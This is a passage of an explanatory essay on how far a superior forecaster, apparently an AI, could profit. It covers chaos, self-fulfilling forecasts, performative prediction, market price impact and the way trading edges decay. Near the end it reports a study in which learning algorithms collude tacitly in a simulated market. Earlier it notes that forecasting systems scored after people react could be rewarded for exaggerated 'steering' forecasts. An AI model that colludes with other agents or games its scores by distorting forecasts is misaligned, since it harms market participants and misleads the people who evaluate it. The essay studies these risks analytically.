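People can also avoid the chaos. AI Impacts describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with a flipper, aim carefully, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, instead of trying to predict a long series of bounces. Similarly, a company that keeps spare stock doesn't need to know when a storm will close the port.

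Sensitive dependence can even make a system easier to control, because a small push can have a large effect. Lorenz's number rule has a balance point at two-thirds, where each number is the same as the last. A tiny deviation from that point doubles at every step, so the sequence soon moves away. But suppose somebody can measure each number to within 0.001 and nudge it by up to 0.003. Once the sequence comes close to two-thirds, they can hold it within 0.002 of that point forever without predicting more than one step ahead.

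This kind of control requires constant nudges, and if they stop, the sequence can escape within about eight steps. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they keep adjusting from day to day. A controller also needs to be able to act on the system, and opponents may try to counteract it. So an AI can't start a chaotic process, leave it alone and rely on it to reach a chosen result years later, but it might be able to guide one that it can keep watching and adjusting.

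Many ways of gaining wealth or power don't require forecasting a chaotic system. To design a better battery, an AI has to predict how the battery will behave, and to break into a computer it has to understand the software. People built ships and moon rockets even though weather is chaotic, so chaos alone doesn't prevent large achievements. The main disagreement is about how much of the world is predictable but not yet understood, and we can't determine that from chaos theory.

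Logarithmic returns can also be valuable to one forecaster if nobody else has them. Extending accurate weather forecasts from ten days to fifteen would be a small improvement for science, but a company that could do so while its rivals could not would know more than they did about next week's energy demand and the state of the crops. The advantage would still be narrow, and it would disappear once others could measure or model the weather equally well.

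### Are economies chaotic?

Something can be unpredictable without being chaotic. People often use "chaotic" loosely for anything complicated, as Barak and Edelman do when they write about long-term strategy. AI Impacts thinks markets probably involve some chaos in the technical sense, because they consist of many people interacting in complicated ways, but says this is hard to prove.

One way to look for chaos is to find two moments in the past when the data looked almost identical, then measure how quickly the data diverged afterward. Lorenz suggested waiting for such a pair in the atmosphere if all other methods of finding its prediction horizon failed. In economic data, a war or a new invention can also make two similar periods diverge, even if the economy isn't chaotic. Economic records are also short, with seventy years of quarterly GDP figures coming to only 280 numbers.

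Economists have run tests like these on output, exchange rates and share prices since the 1980s. They have often found patterns that simple linear models miss, such as large price movements coming in clusters, but no convincing evidence of simple chaos, the kind that a few equations could produce. The tests can't rule out chaos involving many variables, because in a short record it looks just like random noise.

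If a few chaotic equations governed the economy, someone who discovered them could make very accurate short-range forecasts and use the horizon formula to calculate how much better data would extend their range. If instead the economy mostly responds to new shocks, even perfect knowledge of its present state would not reveal future shocks. In a random walk, the simplest model of this kind, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so a forecast four times as far ahead has twice the error. Nobody has a reliable Lyapunov exponent for a whole economy, so nobody can calculate its prediction horizon the way meteorologists estimate the atmosphere's.

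Economies are at least affected by chaotic systems outside them, such as the weather. The price of wheat in three months depends partly on rain that no one can forecast today. Economies are also unpredictable for reasons other than chaos, such as the social influence that made the same song a hit in one Music Lab world and a failure in another.

AI Impacts thinks markets are better described as "anti-inductive", meaning that patterns tend to disappear once people find them and trade on them. Unlike the atmosphere, people react to forecasts about themselves.

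## What happens when a forecast changes its own outcome?

An economic forecast can change the economy because people act on it. This is an example of reflexivity, the two-way influence between what people believe about a social system and how the system behaves. Reflexivity can make a published forecast wrong no matter how much the forecaster knows. It can also make a baseless forecast come true, which gives a trusted forecaster some power over events.

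### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank fails. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

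A forecaster whose prediction starts a bank run will look well informed afterwards, so a good record doesn't always show foresight. To know whether it does, we need to know what would have happened without the forecast. Merton had some evidence of this kind from American unions. Many white union members kept black workers out because they thought of them as strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, many black workers took the work that strikes left open, which seemed to confirm the belief. But black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit black workers.

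A forecast can also make itself wrong. Suppose a navigation app predicts a jam on a bridge at 5 p.m., and enough drivers take another route that the traffic flows freely. The forecast scores badly for accuracy, although it was useful to the drivers and would have been right if nobody had seen it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on forecasts that affect their own outcomes, gives the reverse example, in which a forecast of light traffic attracts drivers and fills the road.

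The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the outcome it predicted.

### When a published forecast can still be right

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the public's reaction in advance, so Morgenstern had been too pessimistic.

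Suppose investors are more willing to back a start-up if a respected forecaster expects it to succeed. When the forecaster publishes a probability *x*, the real chance of success becomes *f*(*x*) = 0.3 + 0.5*x*. A forecast of 30% is then too low, because publishing it makes the real chance 45%, and a forecast of 90% is too high, because publishing it makes the real chance 75%. The forecast is correct only if it equals the chance that results from publishing it. Solving *x* = 0.3 + 0.5*x* gives *x* = 0.6, or 60%.

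Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one exists if the outcome stays within a fixed range and *f* is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument with a square that has the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The graph of a continuous *f* is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal at least once, and the forecast is correct wherever it does.

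The theorem doesn't show how to find that point. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know *f*, including how far people will believe the forecast. If investors trusted the forecaster less, so that *f*(*x*) was 0.3 + 0.2*x*, the correct forecast would be 37.5% instead of 60%. In more realistic economies, a correct forecast may not exist. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

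### Crowds that do the opposite

The proof also fails if the response to the forecast jumps. Suppose everyone in a town wants to go to a bar if less than 60% of the town will be there, and otherwise wants to stay at home. If the published forecast is below 60%, everybody goes, and if it is 60% or higher, nobody does, so no published forecast can be right.

The economist W. Brian Arthur made a similar problem famous in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In his version there is no public forecast, and each of 100 people has to predict the turnout alone. If they all used the same method, their decisions would make its prediction wrong. But when Arthur simulated people who used various rules of thumb and dropped the ones that failed, average attendance settled near 60, although weekly attendance kept fluctuating.

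Public forecasting is also easier when people differ in how much crowding they tolerate. If their limits ranged evenly from an empty bar to a packed one, turnout would fall gradually as the forecast rose, and a forecast of 50% would bring half the town. The outcome is more likely to jump suddenly when an institution acts on a threshold. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cut-off.

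Perdomo proved that a forecaster can stay calibrated even when the response to the forecast jumps, by choosing partly at random what to publish. In the town with the 60% limit, the forecaster could announce 60% on four nights out of ten and just under 60% on the other six. Everybody would come on the six nights and nobody on the four, so the average turnout would match the average forecast. But each night's forecast would be wrong by at least 40 percentage points, and anyone who overlooked the difference between the two figures could not tell from the forecast whether the bar would be full or empty.

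### A device that defeats any announcement

A machine can do the same thing more reliably than a crowd. For example, a device could read the published forecast of whether a lamp will be on at noon, then switch the lamp to the opposite state, so that no yes-or-no forecast can be right. Forecasting a probability hardly helps. If the device switches the lamp on whenever the published probability is below 50%, and off otherwise, the best possible Brier score is 0.25, which anyone could get by forecasting 50% for every event.

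Laplace's demon could know the position of every atom in the device and still be unable to publish a correct forecast, because the announcement helps determine what the lamp does. The limit therefore doesn't come from chaos or missing data. If the demon sealed its forecast in an envelope, the device couldn't react to it, and the forecast could be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani drew the same distinction between public forecasts, which can change events, and private ones, which can't. The demon could also publish a conditional forecast: the lamp will be off if the demon announces "on", and on if the demon announces "off". That would be true, provided the device didn't treat the conditional forecast as an announcement too.

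The forecaster therefore can't publish the correct answer, but can still know it and bet on it. This requires complete secrecy, because a device that could detect the bet or copy the forecaster's reasoning could also react to the private forecast. Traders and strategists face versions of this problem, because large orders move prices and intelligent opponents try to work out what the forecaster expects.

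### Learning from people's reactions

Forecasters rarely know the function *f*, so they often publish a forecast, see what happens, update the forecast and publish again. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues analysed this process for machine-learning models in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model stable if it is the best one for the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

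The table compares two cases where the correct forecast is 60%. In the first, a forecaster publishes the same probability for many start-ups like the one above and then uses the share that succeeded as the next forecast. In the second, a crowd reacts strongly against the forecast, with a turnout of 1.5 − 1.5*x*, capped at 1.

| Round | Forecast for the start-ups | Forecast for the crowd |
| --- | --- | --- |
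| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 55% | 94% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 9% |
| 6 | 59% | 100% |

The start-up forecast approaches 60%. The crowd forecast starts closer to the right answer but moves away from it, and from round 6 on it alternates between 100% and 0%.

Perdomo and his colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the population's sensitivity, the most the data can move when the model changes by one unit. γ and β describe the loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors. γ is the least that the loss curves upward around the best model, and β is the most that a one-unit change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining error by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, in simple examples like these, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1 for the error to shrink.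 It is 0.5 for the start-ups, where the error halves every round, and 1.5 for the crowd, where the error grows.

A forecaster who guessed that the crowd's response was linear could fit a line to the first two rounds and calculate the correct forecast of 60% for the third. That forecaster could do much better than one who only adjusted each forecast to match the previous outcome.

Developers of language models face a related problem when they train new models on text that earlier models generated. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects this problem to the same theory and cites evidence that doing this repeatedly can make the output less varied or degrade it in other ways.

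A stable forecast doesn't necessarily get the best score. Forecasters normally get the best expected Brier score by stating the odds honestly, but not when the forecast changes the odds. For the start-up, the correct forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24. Publishing 100% would raise the real chance to 80% and improve the expected score to 0.20, even though the forecast would be 20 percentage points too high.

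Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, which means pushing the world towards a state where the model makes smaller errors. They contrast it with *learning*, which means predicting the present world better. The kind of retraining in the table doesn't reward steering, because it takes each round's data as given. But if developers selected a forecasting system by its scores after people had reacted to its forecasts, they could inadvertently reward exaggeration.

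### Soros and Lucas

The investor George Soros turned reflexivity into a general theory of markets in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). Economists usually treat a share price as an estimate of what a company is worth. Soros argued that the price can also change what the company is worth, and gave the 1960s boom in American conglomerates as one example.

Suppose a conglomerate and a manufacturer each earn $1 million a year. Investors value the manufacturer at $10 million and the conglomerate at $20 million, because they expect the conglomerate to grow. The conglomerate buys the manufacturer with newly issued shares, so it now has half again as many shares. Its earnings double, so its earnings per share rise by a third, although neither business has improved. Investors see the growth they expected and bid the shares up further, which helps pay for the next purchase. When they lose faith, the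 share price falls and the purchases stop.

Soros's evidence is mostly case histories like this one, along with his own success as an investor. The cases are a good argument that the mechanism exists. But the theory gives no way to predict when a boom will end, which makes it hard to test. Soros could also have made his money through other skills.

Economists often predict a policy's effects from statistical patterns in past data. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that those patterns reflect how people behaved under the old policy, and that people may behave differently once they expect the new one. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique. In the 1960s, for example, many economists thought a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. That works only while the inflation takes people by surprise. Once workers expect it, they ask for higher wages, and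 employers no longer have a reason to hire more of them.

In 1975 the United States had about 9% inflation and 8.5% unemployment, both much higher than ten years earlier. This fits Lucas's argument, although the oil shock of 1973–74 also raised both. But when Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the literature in 1995, they found very little evidence that the problem Lucas described had mattered for the equations economists had tested. People may react to new policies less than he supposed, or more slowly. His argument is still a serious warning for anyone who relies on conditional forecasts, because a new policy may be unlike anything in the data.

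### Option prices and the Black-Scholes formula

The best-known example of a financial theory changing its own market is the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price on or before a future date. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the formula in 1973, the same year the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago.

*An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reports that the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula at first fitted real prices only roughly, and fitted them worse in Chicago than in the older New York market. By the late 1970s the differences in Chicago were too small to matter economically. MacKenzie, a sociologist, thinks this happened partly because traders used the formula. Fischer Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options on the same share that were mispriced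 relative to each other. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which pushed prices towards the formula's values.

The formula also helped make its own assumptions more realistic. It assumes that traders can buy shares entirely with borrowed money, which US rules prohibited. Options dealers later gained an exemption, as long as they held close to the number of shares that the theory gave for limiting their risk.

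The formula's fit has worsened again since the stock market crash of 1987, which MacKenzie cites against the view that the formula was simply correct and traders took a few years to discover it. But he doesn't think that every formula would become accurate if traders used it. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) argues that if Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price, people who bought options at those prices would have kept losing money, others would have profited from the error, and traders would soon have stopped using the formula. He also accepts that a better fit after traders adopt a formula doesn't prove that the formula caused it.

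Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, tested the claim with option prices from the 1870s. He calculated each option's implied volatility, which is how much the share price would have to move for a modern pricing formula to match the option's actual price. For a share with an actual volatility of 30% a year, he estimates that a typical option's implied volatility was 54% in the 1870s and is 36% on a modern exchange. The gap between implied and actual volatility shrank as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, so Mixon attributes most of the change to the exchange and a smaller part to the formula.

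Another of his findings fits MacKenzie's account better. According to the formula, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility. They didn't in the 1870s or the early 2000s, so the close fit in between looks more like a temporary effect of people trading on the formula than a discovery of the one right way to price options. The formula probably moved prices, but less than the opening of a busy exchange did.

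### The power to choose an outcome

Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. If depositors trust a forecaster who says that Merton's bank will survive, they leave their money in it and the bank survives. If the same forecaster says that it will collapse, they withdraw their money and it collapses.

Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding a jam, "hermits". He finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because the announcement determines what everyone expects. The forecaster then needs trust more than information. A large proportion of hermits removes most of the forecaster's ability to make a forecast come true by announcing it, because their reactions push the outcome back towards a single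 equilibrium.

This kind of power is hard to detect. Forecasters who want to keep an accurate record can only give the start-up 60%, but they can predict either outcome for the bank and be right. They could also bet against the bank before predicting its collapse, though regulators might well treat that as market manipulation.

Hardt and his colleagues proposed a way to measure such influence in *Performative Power* (2022). For each action a firm could take, such as changing its published predictions, they calculate how much it would change the firm's users on average. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages. A firm with a lot of this power can profit by changing what its users do as well as by predicting it.

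Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the measure with Google, whose search rankings are in effect predictions of what people want to click on. In an experiment, consistently ranking the top search result lower diverted up to 66% of its clicks. Suppose a website gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, 70% of those visitors arrive when the site is among the top two results, and the average effect is a fifth smaller than in the experiment. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 66%).

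Competition reduces performative power. In a simple model by Hardt and his colleagues, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms offering identical services have none. A much better forecaster would have no identical rival, so it could keep some power for as long as its lead lasted. In the same model, a firm gains power by tailoring its predictions to individuals, which AI systems can do easily.

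Even a monopoly forecaster can only choose among outcomes that people's reactions make possible. The most optimistic forecast raises the start-up's chance of success to 80%, and the most pessimistic one still leaves it at 30%.

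## Why does a trading edge shrink as it is used?

A forecaster who trades on a secret prediction still reveals some of it. Buying a share pushes up its price, and other traders can learn from the rise. An edge in a financial market therefore shrinks with use, and the forecaster's profit depends on how much money they can stake before the edge disappears.

### Relative efficiency

Whether a market is efficient depends on who is trying to beat it. The AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call this relative efficiency in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A price is efficient relative to a trader who can't predict in which direction it is wrong, even if it is badly wrong. Similarly, very advanced aliens would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but we couldn't tell whether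 their estimate was too high or too low.

A market that no human can beat might still be easy for a better forecaster to beat. Most chess players can't find a mistake in the moves of Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, but a chess program can. The poor record of most fund managers against the market is therefore weak evidence about what a superhuman forecaster could earn.

Even a superhuman forecaster would use up each mispricing by trading on it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that nobody in finance has heard of Super Mario and that Nintendo shares sell for a dollar. The first hedge fund to learn about the game buys shares, which raises the price until they are no longer cheap. To keep earning, the fund has to find another mispricing. A better forecaster could find more and larger mispricings, but the profit from each would still be limited.

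Investors can't profit from some pricing mistakes. Someone who knows that houses in a town are overpriced can decline to buy one, but can't easily borrow a house, sell it and buy it back later for less, as traders do with shares.

### Who takes the other side

A seller's willingness to sell is a warning to the buyer, because the seller may know something the buyer doesn't. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) shows how far this reasoning can go. In an example adapted from the paper, two people consider an even $1 bet on whether a share will rise. There are five possible situations, and each person can only partly tell which one they are in.

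| Situation | How likely it is | Chance that the share rises | What the buyer knows | What the seller knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 80% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | It is 5 | It is 4 or 5 |

In situation 3, the buyer thinks the share has a two-thirds chance of rising, and the seller thinks it has a two-thirds chance of falling, so both are inclined to bet. But the seller would refuse in situation 1, so a buyer who knows it is 1 or 2 and meets a willing seller can conclude that it is 2, and should refuse. Likewise, the buyer would never bet in situation 5, so a seller who knows it is 4 or 5 should refuse. That leaves only situation 3, where the real chance is 50% and neither side can expect to gain, so they won't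 bet if they dislike risk even slightly.

Milgrom and Stokey proved that private information never leads to trade if nobody has another reason to trade, everyone agrees on how to interpret that information, and everyone's rationality is common knowledge.

People do trade shares in enormous quantities, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Some people sell to pay for a house or a retirement, and others overrate their own judgment. A superior forecaster depends on having such people to trade with. If everyone recognised its orders and knew how good its forecasts were, they would have little reason to accept those orders.

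Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices can't reflect all the available information. If they did, nobody would pay to gather any, and prices can't reflect information that nobody has gathered.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, any trader can pay a fixed cost to learn part of a stock's future return. The first trader to pay has a large advantage. As more traders pay, prices reflect more of the information and each trader gains less from it, until the gain just covers the cost. Prices are still somewhat wrong then, which they call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". By their formula, when information is cheap, halving its cost roughly halves the fraction of it missing from prices. AI forecasters that do a week's research for a few dollars should therefore shrink the mispricings that research can find,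 provided many traders can use them.

### Kyle's model of the informed trader

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Albert Kyle (1985) calculated how much a trader can expect to earn from knowing exactly what a share will be worth. Kyle's trader is an insider, but the same mathematics applies to a forecaster who predicts the value just as accurately.

The share will turn out to be worth *v*, which varies around today's price *p*₀ with a standard deviation of σᵥ. The informed trader knows *v* and orders *x* shares. Uninformed traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, place a net order of *u* shares, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σᵤ. Market makers see only the total, *x* + *u*, and fill it at their best estimate of *v*. They can't tell how much of the order came from somebody who knows something, so they raise the price by some amount λ for each share in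 the total:

price = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*)

The informed trader's expected profit is the gain per share times the number of shares:

(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)*x*

The trader's profit is greatest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/2λ. The trader therefore stops buying when their own order has moved the price halfway from *p*₀ to the true value, *v*.

The market makers expect this and choose λ accordingly. Their best estimate of *v* rises with the total order at a rate equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the total order. Writing β for 1/2λ, this gives

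λ = βσᵥ²/(β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²)

and solving it gives λ = σᵥ/2σᵤ. The trader's profit for a given *v* is (*v* − *p*₀)²/4λ, which averages

½ × σᵤ × σᵥ

Suppose σᵤ is 1 million shares and σᵥ is $10. The average profit is then $5 million, and each million shares bought raises the price by $5. The table shows what the trader can expect if the share is worth $10 more than its price.

| Shares bought | Rise in price | Gain per share | Expected profit |
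| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | $2.50 | $7.50 | $3.75 million |
| 1,000,000 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5 million |
| 1,500,000 | $7.50 | $2.50 | $3.75 million |
| 2,000,000 | $10.00 | $0 | $0 |

Even with perfect knowledge and unlimited money, the trader can't make more than $5 million. Since the market makers break even, all of this profit comes from the uninformed traders. It would double if they traded twice as much and disappear if they stopped trading.

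One round of trading puts half of the trader's information into the price. In Kyle's model of continuous trading, the trader spreads the orders over the day and expects twice as much profit, but by the close the price contains everything the trader knew.

Partial knowledge is worth surprisingly much. Ramdan Dridi and Laurent Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the profit of a lone trader whose information contains errors. It equals Kyle's figure multiplied by the square root of the share of the variance in *v* that the trader can explain. Explaining 1% of the variance earns a tenth of the maximum, or $500,000 in the example, and explaining a quarter earns half, or $2.5 million. Going from there to perfect foresight only doubles the profit. (The variance in question is what remains after the market has taken account of public information, so explaining even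 1% of it may be hard.)

The doubling assumes the market makers know how good the trader is. Suppose they believe the trader's forecasts explain a quarter of the variance, when the forecasts have become perfect. They will set λ at half the proper level, and the trader will earn $10 million on average instead of $5 million. A forecaster could therefore profit a great deal from an unnoticed improvement, until the market makers learned from their losses and raised λ.

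### Rivals with the same knowledge

Competition reduces the profit much faster than errors do. If *n* traders all know *v*, each orders less than a lone trader would, but their combined order is larger and moves the price closer to the true value. Dridi and Germain give each trader's profit as σᵤσᵥ/((*n* + 1)√*n*). The traders' combined profit is therefore 2√*n*/(*n* + 1) times a lone trader's profit.

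| Traders who know *v* | Total profit | Profit of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2 | $4.7 million | $2.4 million |
| 4 | $4 million | $1 million |
| 10 | $2.9 million | $290,000 |
| 100 | $1 million | $9,900 |

With ten traders, each earns about 6% of what a lone trader would. They could earn more if they all agreed to order less, but each would then gain by secretly ordering a little extra.

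Rivals reduce one another's profits less if they make different mistakes. By the same formulas, ten traders whose forecasts each explain a quarter of the variance, with unrelated errors, earn $3.7 million between them. Ten perfect forecasters earn only $2.9 million between them, because their orders are more alike. Ten funds that rent the same AI forecaster would be closer to the second group, since they would share its errors as well as its insights and so place similar orders.

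In the case most relevant to a superior forecaster, one perfect trader competes with nine others who each explain a quarter of the variance. The perfect trader earns about $2.3 million and each of the others about $190,000. That is about twelve times as much as each rival, but less than half of what the perfect trader would earn alone.

### The square-root law

Real prices respond to large orders along a curve, not along Kyle's straight line. Since the early 1980s, many studies have found that the average price impact of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. The usual formula is

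price move = *c* × σ × √(*Q*/*V*)

where *Q* is the number of shares ordered, *V* the number that normally change hands in a day, and σ the typical daily price movement.

The best test so far is *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which analysed every account that traded liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. It tracked how each trader split large orders into small ones, and measured the exponent separately for 2,299 combinations of share and period. The exponent would be 0.5 under an exact square-root law. The average was 0.489, but the method has a small bias and gave the same figure for a simulated market that followed the law exactly. The constant *c* averaged 0.84.

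The law gives a rough idea of a strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can use before price impact consumes the profit. Take a share that typically moves 2% a day, with $100 million of trading. A trader expects it to rise by 0.5% once the market learns what the trader knows. The best order is the one that pushes the price up by the whole 0.5%, which is about $8.8 million. On average the trader pays two-thirds of that rise, because the early purchases are cheaper, and so keeps a third of the edge, or about $15,000. An order of $20 million would lose the entire profit. A trader with half the edge would make only an eighth as much money, because both the best order and the gain per share would be smaller. (This treats *c* as fixed. Kyle's market makers would raise prices faster if they knew that traders had become better informed.)

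These figures may not hold for very small or very large orders. *Co-impact* (2018), a study of institutional trading, finds that the law works well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of the day's volume. Below that range, impact is closer to proportional to order size, as *Order flow and price formation* (2021) also reports.

A trading edge shrinks partly because funds crowd into the same trades. *Co-impact* finds that when several funds buy the same share at once, the square-root law applies to their combined order. If ten funds with the same forecast place equal orders, the price moves about 3.2 times as far as it would for one fund alone, so each fund pays more for the same number of shares.

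A skilled trader can't avoid this price impact by appearing uninformed. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) randomly reassigned orders among traders in the Tokyo data, creating large orders that no one had planned. These artificial orders had the same impact as real ones. The impact therefore seems to arise mechanically from the orders themselves, regardless of who places them or what the trader knows.

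### How much to bet

A trader also has to decide how much of their own money to risk. Kyle's trader doesn't mind risk, but a real one who keeps staking everything on good bets will sooner or later lose it all. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published the standard solution, now called the Kelly rule, which is to stake the fraction of wealth that gives the highest long-run growth rate. For a bet at even odds with a probability *p* of winning, that fraction is 2*p* − 1.

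If *p* is 55%, the rule is to stake 10% of wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9, so the average growth rate is 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.5% per bet.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 0.50% |
| 20% | −0.01% |
| 30% | −1.6% |

An overconfident trader who thinks the chance of winning is 60% when it is really 55% will stake 20% of their wealth, and that wealth will not grow. Good calibration is therefore worth money to a trader, even though it did little for the weather forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every day.

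At 0.5% per bet, wealth doubles about every 140 bets, as long as the trader can find people to take ever larger bets. Suppose nobody will accept a bet of more than $1 million. The cap doesn't matter until the trader has $10 million. After that, the trader gains $100,000 per bet on average, however rich they become. Getting from $10 million to $1 billion takes about 9,900 bets, compared with about 920 if the stakes could keep growing. Wealth stops compounding once the trader reaches the cap, unless they find new markets or more bets.

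### How rivals wear down an edge

A profitable pattern usually becomes less profitable once other people know about it. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 company characteristics that academic papers had found to predict share returns. A strategy based on one of these characteristics buys the shares with the highest predicted returns and bets against those with the lowest. The average strategy earned 26% less after the original data ended but before publication than it had in the original data, and 58% less after publication.

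The first drop, of 26%, can't come from people reading the published paper, so McLean and Pontiff treat it as the most that statistical flukes in the original studies could explain. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the predictor and traded on it. The drop was smaller where the shares were costly to trade. But over 40% of the original return remained after publication, so rivals can take years to remove even a published edge, and a secret one should last longer.

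Rivals with the same strategy can also hurt one another suddenly. From 7 to 9 August 2007, many "quant" funds, which choose shares by computer, lost heavily while the overall market moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losers and bets against its winners. It lost 6.9% over those three days and regained 5.9% on 10 August.

Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Its sales pushed prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then had to sell too. This could happen even if every fund was right about what the shares were worth. Khandani and Lo inferred the forced selling from price patterns, without seeing the funds' accounts, but the rapid rebound fits their explanation well.

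In the same simulation, the strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo argue that funds borrowed more and placed larger bets to keep their profits up as the edge shrank. Heavy debt made the funds vulnerable, because a fund could be right about prices in the long run and still have to sell on 9 August, the day before the rebound.

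Other edges depend on speed. Irene Aldridge's survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how a trading firm whose quotes are slightly out of date loses money to the first rival that reaches the exchange. Every firm has to buy faster equipment to avoid this, and competition takes away what they gain. On the London Stock Exchange, races to trade on outdated quotes last microseconds and account for a substantial share of trading. A slow, careful forecaster would earn nothing from these races, though it could still profit from forecasts that take weeks to come true.

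A trader whose behaviour is predictable can also become a target. In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders worked out how an American broker's trading program changed its prices after small trades. They made small purchases to push a price up, then sold the program a larger holding at the higher price. Norway's supreme court acquitted them in 2012. In 2015, an American jury convicted Michael Coscia of "spoofing", or placing orders he meant to cancel. His large fake orders made it look as if prices were about to move, and he took the other side of trades with those who reacted. He made about $1.4 million in under three months.

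False information can do more damage. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US shares briefly lost about $136 billion. Many people blamed trading programs that read the news. A better forecaster should be harder to fool, but anyone who could profit by fooling it would also put more effort into trying.

### AI traders that learn to collude

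Rivals shrink a trading edge only if they compete with each other. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether AI traders would. They replaced the informed traders in an extended version of Kyle's model with simple learning algorithms. Each algorithm was given the share's value and learned by trial and error how much to order. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and each was designed to maximise only its own profit.

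In the main experiments, two traders ended up ordering less than competitors would. Their average profits lay between the competitive level and that of a perfect cartel. If the price impact of each share stays the same, forming a perfect cartel raises the profits of two traders by only about 12%, but it triples the profits of ten. Collusion could therefore preserve much of the value that competition among many traders would destroy.

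The algorithms reached this result in two ways. When uninformed trading was fairly steady and many investors ignored information, the algorithms learned to punish one another. If the price moved further than expected, which suggested that one of them had ordered too much, they all traded aggressively for a while and everyone's profits fell. Dou and his colleagues proved that rational traders could sustain the same arrangement.

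In other conditions the algorithms colluded by mistake, which Dou and his colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Large orders have more variable results than small ones. After an unlucky loss, an algorithm would stop placing large orders and so never learn that they were profitable on average. Because all the algorithms did this, they all earned more.

It is unclear how much of this would happen in a real market. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds of trading to settle, and all the traders used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and his colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. They also argue that no trader would want to adopt a better algorithm, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would fall. But trading firms have spent heavily on that kind of mutually costly competition in their races for speed, which suggests they would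 upgrade anyway. A much better forecaster would also have little reason to hold back for the sake of weaker rivals.

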